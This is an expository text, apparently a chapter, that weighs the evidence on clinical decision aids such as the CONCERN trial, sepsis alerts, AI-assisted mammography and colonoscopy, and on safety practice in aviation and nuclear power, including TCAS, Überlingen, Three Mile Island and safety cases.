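In a stepped-wedge trial, wards start using the aid at different times, in random order. Hospitals like this design because every ward eventually gets the aid. But more wards have the aid in the later months, so other changes over time can be mistaken for effects of the aid.

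### A score made from nurses' behaviour

The 74 wards in that example were in the trial of CONCERN, an early warning system that estimates a patient's risk from what nurses do. Nurses often worry about a patient before the vital signs cross any limit. They record their concerns. But colleagues rarely read these notes, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which sets out the idea behind CONCERN.

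The CONCERN system uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to detect signs that they are worried about a patient. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti (2025) gives the examples of a nurse who checks vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires only every six, and a nurse who holds back a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is near 60 when it is usually near 90. The system also takes into account whether checks happen at unusual times. Every hour, it uses the past 24 hours of records to rate the patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours as green, yellow or red.

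The rating appears as a coloured icon in the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The icon does not interrupt them, but they can open it to see what raised the score and how the score has changed.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised 53 ordinary wards and 21 intensive care units at four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. Half of the units displayed the system's icon and half continued usual care. The trial ran for a year at each health system between 2020 and 2022.

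| First event during the stay | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
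| Discharged alive with none of these | 30,754 (93.1%) | 25,521 (91.6%) | 1.11 (1.09–1.13) |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly events happen in two groups. A ratio of 0.64 means that at any point in the stay, a patient on a CONCERN ward was 36% less likely to die than a similar patient under usual care. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, puts the difference at one fewer death per 250 patients. Stays averaged 6.6 days on CONCERN wards and 7.2 days under usual care. Rossetti and colleagues report an 11.2% reduction, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 implies about 9%. Readmissions within 30 days were about the same in both groups.

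Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by a quarter in the trial. The researchers had hoped to reduce them, according to the 2021 protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. They now argue that early transfer gives doctors a chance to prevent something worse. That explanation fits the lower death rate and shorter stays, but some of the extra transfers may have been unnecessary. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher who admires the trial, asks whether each rescue was "ever going to be needed". Liu, in *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*, advises hospitals to add intensive care beds before adopting the system.

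### Which deaths the trial counted

The five rows of the table add up to the number of stays because each stay appears only under its first event. A patient who developed sepsis and then died counts as a sepsis case, and one who died after an unplanned transfer to intensive care counts as a transfer. The 36% reduction therefore covers only deaths that did not follow any of the other events.

CONCERN increased transfers to intensive care, and deaths after transfer were not counted. The death count could therefore have fallen because some patients died in intensive care instead of on the ward. This probably does not explain the whole result. At usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths but only 58 more transfers, or about 100 more after the researchers' adjustments. Deaths after sepsis were also left out, so a count of all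 deaths in hospital is needed to determine how many lives the system saved.

The researchers also left out patients who had a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any of the events in the table. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders sooner, this exclusion would have removed more dying patients from the CONCERN group's figures.

Usual care had 12 of the 21 intensive care units, and its patients had slightly more long-term illness. These two other differences between the groups seem less worrying, because adjusting for both barely changed the hazard ratio. Patients also moved between wards with and without the icon, so the researchers assigned each event to the ward where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. Doctors who worked on both kinds of ward may have brought some of the benefit to usual-care patients, which would make CONCERN look less useful than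 it is.

The trial is strong evidence that the system changed care and fairly good evidence that it prevented some deaths. The size of the reduction in deaths is much less certain than the narrow confidence interval suggests.

### An algorithm that depends on intuition

The CONCERN trial tested whether sharing nurses' judgement helps, so its result should not be read as a win for algorithms over intuition. Nurses in the comparison group were presumably just as worried about their patients, but they had no icon to pass that worry on to the rest of the team. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says that the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions" of nurses. The system divides the work much as Dawes recommended, with experts noticing the signs and a formula combining them.

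Nurses' behaviour seems to provide information that vital signs lack. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, used intensive care records from 208 US hospitals to predict deaths and cardiac arrests 12 hours ahead. They compared a standard vital-signs score, a model that used only how often nurses recorded observations, and a model that used both.

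| Model | Sensitivity | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 24% | 12% |
| How often nurses recorded observations | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 26% |

The second model used only how often someone had recorded a patient's blood pressure, not the readings themselves, yet its alarms were right more often than those of the vital-signs score. However, nurses may check a patient more often because a doctor has told them to. Gleason adds that a relative who rushes out to fetch a nurse can also lead to extra checks. The model's alarms may therefore reflect the worry of everyone around the patient, and some of that worry surely comes from deliberation. The records don't distinguish a nurse who checks again after thinking through the last reading from one who has a bad feeling.

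The trial can't show whether the algorithm was necessary. A button that let nurses mark a patient as worrying might have worked as well, or busy nurses might have forgotten to press it. A third group of wards with such a button would have shown which.

Relying on nurses' behaviour also makes the system fragile. Gleason notes that charting habits vary between wards, and that nurses on hectic shifts may record observations long after making them. Nurses might also change what they record once they know it affects a score. The researchers had planned for this by allowing a new version of the model every three months, but after a check during the trial they concluded that no update was needed.

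### Other trials that counted deaths

A much simpler alert may also save lives. In the SCREEN trial, 45 wards in Saudi Arabia introduced a sepsis alert in random order. The alert went off when a patient had two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. This is tallying, one of Gigerenzer's heuristics. According to Critical Care Reviews, after adjustment, patients on wards with the alert were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (risk ratio 0.85, interval 0.77–0.93). But the unadjusted death rates were 3.2% with the alert and 3.1% without it.

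Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published article for never discussing whether the benefit was large enough to matter to patients. The criticism is fair, but the unadjusted rates are also a poor guide to the benefit. In a stepped-wedge trial, patients who get the alert mostly arrive later than those who don't, and the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through this trial. The analysis therefore had to adjust for time, so the result depends on how well a statistical model separated the alert's effect from the pandemic's.

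*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a trial with 15,965 patients that tested warning doctors when an AI model classified a patient's electrocardiogram as showing a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings had died, compared with 4.3% in the group without them. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70–0.99), so the true effect could be anything from large to negligible.

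Alerts can also fail to help patients. In 2021, Perry Wilson and colleagues published a trial of a pop-up that alerted doctors to acute kidney injury. They randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in one US health system. Kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% without it. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with the alert died, compared with 8.6% without it. Nobody has convincingly explained this difference, and it may be due to chance because it appeared in a subgroup. Alerts for some patients may have changed how doctors treated others, which could have hidden a benefit but can't easily explain the extra deaths.

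Studies without randomisation are harder to trust. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies and finds that alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. An alert can produce a similar figure just by adding milder cases to the count. Suppose 14 of 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die. If an alert leads doctors to diagnose 20 more patients who would have recovered anyway, 14 of 120 die, and the death rate falls by 17% even though the same people died.

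### Better care without better health

Most trials of decision aids measure what clinicians do. In 2020, Janice Kwan and colleagues combined 122 controlled trials of decision support, covering about 1.2 million patients. The aids raised the share of patients who got the recommended care, such as a vaccination or a test, by 5.8 percentage points. In the 30 trials that also measured results such as blood pressure control, the share of patients who reached the target rose by a median of 0.3 percentage points.

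Because of this gap, an evaluator cannot assume that patients benefit whenever clinicians follow more of an aid's recommendations. The extra care may still have helped, since a vaccination may prevent an illness years later and few trials last long enough to detect that. These trials also predate language models, and many of the aids were simple reminders.

The largest field study of language-model advice shows the same gap. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues at OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for optional advice, and red for a possible safety problem that they had to look at. Much like the critiquing system for identifying antibodies, the tool commented after the clinician had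 worked on the case.

Independent doctors reviewed a random sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, which is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. Later, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

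Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so detecting a modest benefit to their health would take a far larger study. A more serious objection is that the reviewers worked from written notes, and a tool that comments on notes could improve the notes more than the care. OpenAI also helped run the study, which tested its own model. Current models are much better than GPT-4o, so they could probably prevent more errors, but only if clinicians act on the advice. At Penda, the benefit appeared only after managers had worked to get clinicians to use the tool.

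### Finding more cancers

Screening trials can count the cancers found after a scan that seemed clear, a measure that falls between process and health outcomes. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomised more than 105,000 women. In the usual group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

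| Result | With AI (53,043 women) | Two radiologists (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues set out to show that AI was not much worse, meaning that it increased later cancers by less than 20%. AI passed this test, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer later cancers to 18% more. The trial found 12% fewer with AI, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.41), so the report on ecancer goes beyond the evidence when it says that AI reduced later cancers by 12%.

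Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found in that group afterwards. Since random assignment made the two groups similar, most of the additional cancers would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years. The next round of screening would have found some of these, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused any harm, in which case treatment could only have harmed the women who received it. Later screening rounds should show how many were of each kind. The trial is very good evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without making screening worse, at least with experienced radiologists and this AI system.

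### After the aid is in use

A trial tests one version of an aid in one period, but hospitals may use the aid for years. They also often adopt aids without a trial. The first Epic sepsis model was already running in hundreds of hospitals when Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in 2021.

A Michigan team checked the scores of Epic's sepsis model against 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76–0.83, but the team found 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. It flagged 183 of the 2,552 septic patients before their doctors had started timely treatment, so it could have sped up care for at most 7% of them.

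Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it, but choosing a different threshold does not change the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Better objections are that the two sides defined sepsis differently and that Michigan is only one health system. Part of the gap may also come from timing, because the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which reflect doctors' own suspicions of sepsis.

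A model's performance can also change after a good start. When COVID-19 reached the United States, researchers tracked the sepsis model's alerts at 24 hospitals. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, but the daily number of alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The software was the same, so the increase came from a change in the patients. Michigan turned its alerts off in April 2020. A hospital could spot this kind of change within days by counting alerts, without waiting to find out which patients had sepsis.

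People also pay less attention to each alert when they get more of them. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied reminders sent to 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. At that rate, a clinician who accepts half of single reminders would accept about 17% when there are four. Fatigue may not fully explain this, since patients who trigger many reminders often have more complicated cases. But acceptance also fell when reminders were repeated, which fits the idea that people learn to ignore what they have already seen.

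CONCERN shows an icon instead of interrupting anyone with a pop-up, which may be one reason it worked. The disadvantage is that a hospital can't tell whether a nurse looked at the icon and ignored it, whereas it can count dismissed pop-ups.

### Working without the aid again

Clinicians may also lose skills that they no longer practise. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor works. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

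| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, so a doctor who finds fewer of them may be leaving patients at risk. The drop of 6 percentage points in adenoma detection is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who got used to the AI's marks became less attentive without them.

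The last row makes loss of skill a less certain explanation, because doctors found fewer adenomas after AI arrived even when they were using it. They also did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so they may have been more rushed. The patients may have differed too, since nobody randomised them between the periods. Loss of skill is a plausible explanation for part of the drop, but I would not treat 6 points as a measure of it. A better study would randomise doctors to work with or without AI for some months and then test all of them without it.

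In the Penda study, by contrast, clinicians who had AI Consult triggered fewer red warnings as the months passed, even before they had seen any advice on the visit. The share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. The clinicians may have learned to avoid mistakes, or to write notes that didn't trigger warnings. It could contribute to the difference in results that the colonoscopy AI does the searching for the doctor, while AI Consult comments on work clinicians have already done.

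### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. Roughly, the software must not analyse images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's judgement without directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

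To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what information the software uses, how it works, what data it was built on and how well it did in tests. The software should also tell the user about problems with the patient's data, such as a missing result. According to the FDA's March 2026 public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a language model can qualify if it gives clinicians enough information to check its output.

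Urgent decisions fail this condition because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review anything. It also says automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can therefore go unregulated, while software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't. Sepsis alarms count as devices, and so do alerts based on hourly heart rate and oxygen readings.

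The boundary is still vague. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined when a decision is time-critical. At the March briefing, officials said that some predictions about the next 24 hours may qualify after all, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. A system like CONCERN, which predicts the next 24 hours but shows only an icon, seems to fall near that boundary.

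Having someone check an aid in advance makes sense if its users can't check it themselves. The rule is weaker in assuming that clinicians who can review a recommendation will do so effectively. Eleven of Manzey's students opened every reading that contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway. In Jabbour's trial, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. The FDA says developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but it does not recommend a particular test. An obvious one would be to include some wrong recommendations and count how many clinicians catch them.

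Classifying an aid as a medical device doesn't guarantee that it helps patients either. Many devices reach the US market without a trial like CONCERN's because they are similar enough to one already on sale.

The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on human oversight. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it, and the Act specifically mentions making them aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

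These duties do not apply yet because amendments postponing them are now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027. Most hospital decision aids that count as high-risk will probably fall under the later deadline for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives that deadline as 2 August 2028. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards are ready first.

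Those standards will matter a great deal because Skitka's experiment with reminders and training suggests that awareness alone is weak protection. If a standard required developers to measure how often overseers catch an aid's mistakes, a warning label would be much less likely to be enough.

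## Operating records and safety cases in aviation and nuclear power

In aviation and nuclear power, the failures that matter most are too rare to count in a trial. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that a typical target for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft system is fewer than one per billion hours. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, they fly 60 million hours together. At one failure per billion hours, the chance that any of them will ever have the failure is only about 6%.

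### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

Suppose that failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

To show a failure rate below one per billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate that many. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a significant change to the software would arguably reset the count to zero.

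A trial would be no easier. If aircraft without an aid collided once per 100 million flight hours and the aid halved this rate, researchers would expect ten collisions without the aid and five with it after a billion hours in each group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Engineers can calculate very low failure rates by combining systems. If two independent systems each fail once per 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once per ten billion hours. But if 1% of failures affect both systems, they will fail together about once per ten million hours, a thousand times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against simply assuming independence, even when separate teams developed the systems.

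Airlines and nuclear operators therefore depend on other evidence: records of common but less serious events, investigations of the few accidents, and arguments about how the whole system works.

### How often crews follow TCAS

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, issues advisories often enough for them to be counted. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) work for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic control. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, they used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 resolution advisories (RAs) that lasted at least eight seconds and could score pilot compliance for all but 144.

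| Advisory | Followed after 8 seconds | Flown the opposite way after 8 seconds | Followed after 12 seconds | Flown the opposite way after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 18% | 21% | 16% |
| Descend | 25% | 6% | 31% | 6% |
| Stop descending | 42% | 41% | 68% | 15% |
| Stop climbing | 44% | 43% | 58% | 22% |
| All scored advisories | 38% | 34% | 55% | 17% |

The remaining responses were too weak or too strong. The 12-second figures cover only advisories that lasted that long.

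The eight-second figures understate how often pilots complied. International guidance gives a pilot five seconds to react and assumes a gentle manoeuvre. An aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so a response that follows the guidance takes 8.1 seconds. An aircraft that was climbing fast may still be climbing after eight seconds, even though its pilot is already levelling off. The 12-second figures are a better measure, but crews had still followed only about a fifth of the climb advisories by then.

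An earlier Eurocontrol study found a lower error rate. Fortune (2015) reports that about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. The two studies may have scored responses differently, so the difference in error rates does not show that pilots have become worse.

Radar shows what an aircraft did but not why. Pilots may ignore an advisory because they can see the other aircraft, which the rules sometimes allow. This is probably not the main reason, because compliance was poor even at high altitude, where aircraft close on each other faster and are harder to see in time. Above 29,000 feet, crews had followed only four of 28 climb advisories eight seconds after receiving them.

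Many advisories may also seem unnecessary to crews. About 65% told the crew to level off, typically because the aircraft was quickly approaching its assigned altitude while another flew at the next level. A crew that already intends to level off may see no danger, and will usually be right. Gaps in training may explain some of the remaining non-compliance. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, training covers rarer advisories, such as those that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time. However, only about 5% of pilots involved in cases of non-compliance reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

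Poor compliance can remove much of an aid's benefit. Suppose, using invented risk figures, that following an advisory removes 90% of the collision risk, a weak or excessive response leaves the risk unchanged, and flying the opposite way doubles it. With the 12-second compliance figures, the remaining risk is 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 1 + 0.17 × 2, or about 0.68 of the original. The aid then removes only about a third of the risk, instead of the 90% it would remove if every crew followed the advisory. Crews may comply more often when the danger is obvious, however. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed further apart vertically when crews followed the advisory, but FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol could not draw statistically significant conclusions from its analysis.

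Designers can also reduce the pilot's part in the response. Airbus offers one function that helps crews follow an advisory using the autopilot or flight director, and another that prevents some advisories in crowded airspace. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add compliance measures to its shared flight-data service in 2025. An airline that finds a case in its own data can ask the pilots what happened, which a radar analyst cannot do.

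### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on both aircraft. They had been cruising at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles, and both had a working collision avoidance system (TCAS). *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the final minutes.

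| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews heard "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev began to descend. TCAS announced "Climb, climb" in the Tupolev and "Descend, descend" in the Boeing |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot and began to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the command to climb. The instructor in charge replied that the controller was guiding them down |
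| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to descend, then gave the wrong direction for the other aircraft |
| 22 | TCAS commanded the Boeing to descend faster, and the captain did so |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent, but the controller did not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot pointed this out |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

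The controller's instruction and the TCAS advice would each probably have worked if both crews had followed it. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed, the distance would have been greater. The danger came from combining the two, so both could have passed a test that scored them separately.

The Tupolev crew made the opposite mistake to automation bias by trusting a human controller over a machine that was right. The controller had spoken first, and the BFU believes the crew would otherwise have followed TCAS. The copilot who objected sat behind the pilots and had no official role on the flight. Nobody pointed out that the Boeing was probably receiving the opposite command, or that the controller could not see either command.

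The crew's manual also gave contradictory instructions. It prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory but described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. The crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator because their simulators lacked the equipment. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control. Investigators thought pilots could take this to mean that the controller always had priority.

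The controller was covering two workstations that night because a colleague was resting. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the on-screen collision warning, and nothing on the screen showed that the warning was off. The warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller needed to act at least 103 seconds before the collision to keep the aircraft properly separated, so the warning would have left about 47 seconds to act. A controller in Karlsruhe did get a warning but could not reach Zurich by phone.

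Conflicts between controllers' instructions and TCAS commands were known before the Überlingen collision in July 2002. In January 2001, a Japanese controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending against a TCAS command to climb, while the other aircraft followed its own TCAS command to descend. The two aircraft narrowly avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden final manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. EUROCONTROL (2002) was preparing a bulletin that described such a case when the Überlingen collision happened.

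In October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller told them. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly in November 2003. A later version of TCAS, now compulsory in Europe, is better at reversing its commands when one crew does not comply. But the radar data show that some crews still do not comply, despite the clear rule.

### Three Mile Island and the aids that followed

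The worst accident at a US commercial nuclear plant began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

Three readings misled the operators:

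- **The valve light.** It went out when the electrical signal to close the valve was sent, although the valve stayed open.
- **The temperature beyond the valve.** It was high, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to high readings.
- **The water level in the pressuriser.** This tank controls the pressure in the cooling system. A high level normally meant that the system had plenty of water, but steam forming elsewhere was now pushing water into the tank. No instrument directly measured the water level around the fuel.

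The operators' training had emphasised the danger of overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency water that had started flowing automatically. About half the core eventually melted. The pressuriser level had been a valid cue in normal operation, but it became misleading in the accident. Checking whether the readings fitted together, as Mosier recommends for pilots, might have helped, because a full system should not have been losing pressure.

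A supervisor who had arrived during the accident prompted operators to close a backup valve, which stopped the leak. David Woods's 1984 analysis of 99 simulated emergencies suggests that being an outsider helped the supervisor. Crews detected about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions but none of their misdiagnoses, which only outsiders caught. In later simulations by Roth and colleagues, members of the same crew sometimes corrected a diagnosis, so an outsider is useful but not always necessary.

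After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators required several aids, including a meter that compares the coolant's temperature with its boiling point at the current pressure. At 150 times atmospheric pressure, water boils at about 342°C, so coolant at 290°C has a margin of 52 degrees. If the pressure falls by half, the boiling point drops to about 290°C and the margin disappears. During the accident, the operators had both temperature and pressure readings but had to combine them themselves.

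Another aid, the safety parameter display, shows the most important information about the reactor, its cooling system and the containment building in one place, so the crew can tell whether the plant is safe without finding the cause of a problem. Symptom-based procedures likewise let the crew choose actions without first finding the cause.

In 1989, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported that many of the safety displays it had reviewed did not fully meet its requirements. There is better evidence for the procedures, since even crews who followed them by rote in Roth's simulations would eventually have prevented severe core damage.

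US commercial reactors have accumulated more than 4,000 reactor-years without a core meltdown since 1979. By the rule of three, this shows only that the meltdown rate is probably below about one per 1,300 reactor-years. Showing a rate below one per 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The record also cannot isolate the effect of displays and procedures, because equipment, inspections and operator training changed as well.

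### What an accident report can establish

An accident report can establish how a failure happens. Recordings from Überlingen show that a crew can hear a correct command, discuss it and still do the opposite. One case is enough to prove that this can happen and to justify removing a contradiction from a manual.

An accident investigation cannot establish how often a conflict leads to an accident, because investigators do not see the flights on which crews faced the same conflict and landed safely. It also cannot show how many accidents an aid has prevented. Researchers have to estimate that number in simulations, which depend on assumptions about how pilots respond.

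Records of less serious events can reveal a failure mechanism before it kills anyone. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was at low power, they found the problem in about 20 minutes, and the core was undamaged. But the operators at Three Mile Island had not been taught the lesson before the accident there.

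Orasanu and Martin warn that hindsight can distort how people judge a decision, and a medical experiment shows how large the effect can be. In 1991, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in cases where patients had been injured. Some saw a version in which the injury was temporary, and others saw the same case with a permanent injury. The anaesthetists rated the care as appropriate about 30 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent.

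If the Boeing's captain had reacted slowly at Überlingen, the same decision by the instructor might have kept the aircraft apart, and few people would have heard of it. A fairer review would stop the recording at the moment of decision and ask experienced pilots what they would do, without telling them how the flight ended. These pilots should also review flights that ended safely, or they will soon guess that every case is an accident.

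### Arguing that the whole system is safe

When testing cannot show whether a system is safe enough, engineers write a safety case. They make a claim about the whole system in a particular setting, break it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each. They then explain why the smaller claims together establish the main one.

A simple case for TCAS might claim that it will keep two airliners apart when a controller has failed to. This depends on at least four smaller claims:

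1. TCAS detects the other aircraft in time.
2. Its commands separate the aircraft if both crews follow them.
3. Crews follow the commands.
4. Nobody gives a crew a conflicting instruction that they will follow instead.

Engineers can support the first two with tests and simulations. The Überlingen collision exposed the weakness of the other two, which concern people and rules. Bloomfield and Rushby say that aviation failures usually arise there. They blame requirements that overlooked a hazard, and know of no accident in a modern aircraft that happened because the software did not meet its specification. In their example, the Boeing 737 MAX, the designers did not address the danger that a single faulty sensor could repeatedly push the nose down.

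Bloomfield and Rushby see two further problems with AI. Engineers normally rely on knowing how a system works, but they cannot fully explain how a trained model reaches its answers. The developer of a general-purpose model also does not know where people will use it, and so cannot list the hazards. Tests such as having people try to make the model fail are useful, but Bloomfield and Rushby think they give very little confidence on their own. Even if a model passes 10,000 tests, the safety case still needs a reason to expect similar results in use.

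They recommend adding a guard, a simpler system that checks the AI's output and that engineers can verify thoroughly. This works when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A guard could reject a recommendation that would take a reactor outside its pressure limits. A guard that recognises a plausible but wrong diagnosis would be much harder to build, because checking a diagnosis may take as much knowledge as making one. This limits how much guards can help in hospitals, although a hospital aid rarely needs to be as reliable as a flight control system.

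Safety cases can also mislead their writers, because someone who sets out to prove that a system is safe may overlook evidence that it is not. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want writers to record specific doubts and either answer them or accept them as remaining risks. For example, a safety case for a diagnostic aid might claim that operators will catch its mistakes because a procedure requires them to check the readings. One doubt is that people can check the readings and still follow a wrong diagnosis, as some of Manzey's students did. To answer it, the developer would need to give real operators wrong diagnoses from the aid and measure how often they catch them.

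### Testing a control room with real crews

The NRC's guide to reviewing human factors, NUREG-0711, includes this kind of test. Developers first decide which tasks to automate and justify the choice. As Stein notes, they must also examine the work of monitoring the automation and show that operators can take over if it fails. They then design the displays, procedures and training, and finally test everything together.

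For this final test, trained crews work in a simulator that closely reproduces the finished control room. They handle normal operation, accidents, and failures of the displays and automation. Developers choose the pass criteria in advance. Evaluators check whether the crew keeps the plant safe and completes critical tasks in time, and they measure the crew's workload and understanding of the situation. If a problem appears, the developers have to resolve it and may need to test again.

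This is the closest either field comes to a full test of joint performance. It can reveal problems that separate tests would miss, such as an alarm that distracts the crew from a procedure. But few crews are available. If ten crews all succeed in a scenario, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would succeed about 5% of the time. Running more scenarios with the same crews helps less than testing new crews would, because results from the same crew are not independent. The test also shows little about how crews will behave after years in which the automation has almost never failed.

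### What regulators require of machine learning

AI that advises doctors is already common in medicine, partly because the doctor remains responsible for catching its mistakes. The National Academies point out that this conflicts with the usual approach to safety-critical systems, in which developers must show before a system is used that it is safe without relying on a person to intervene.

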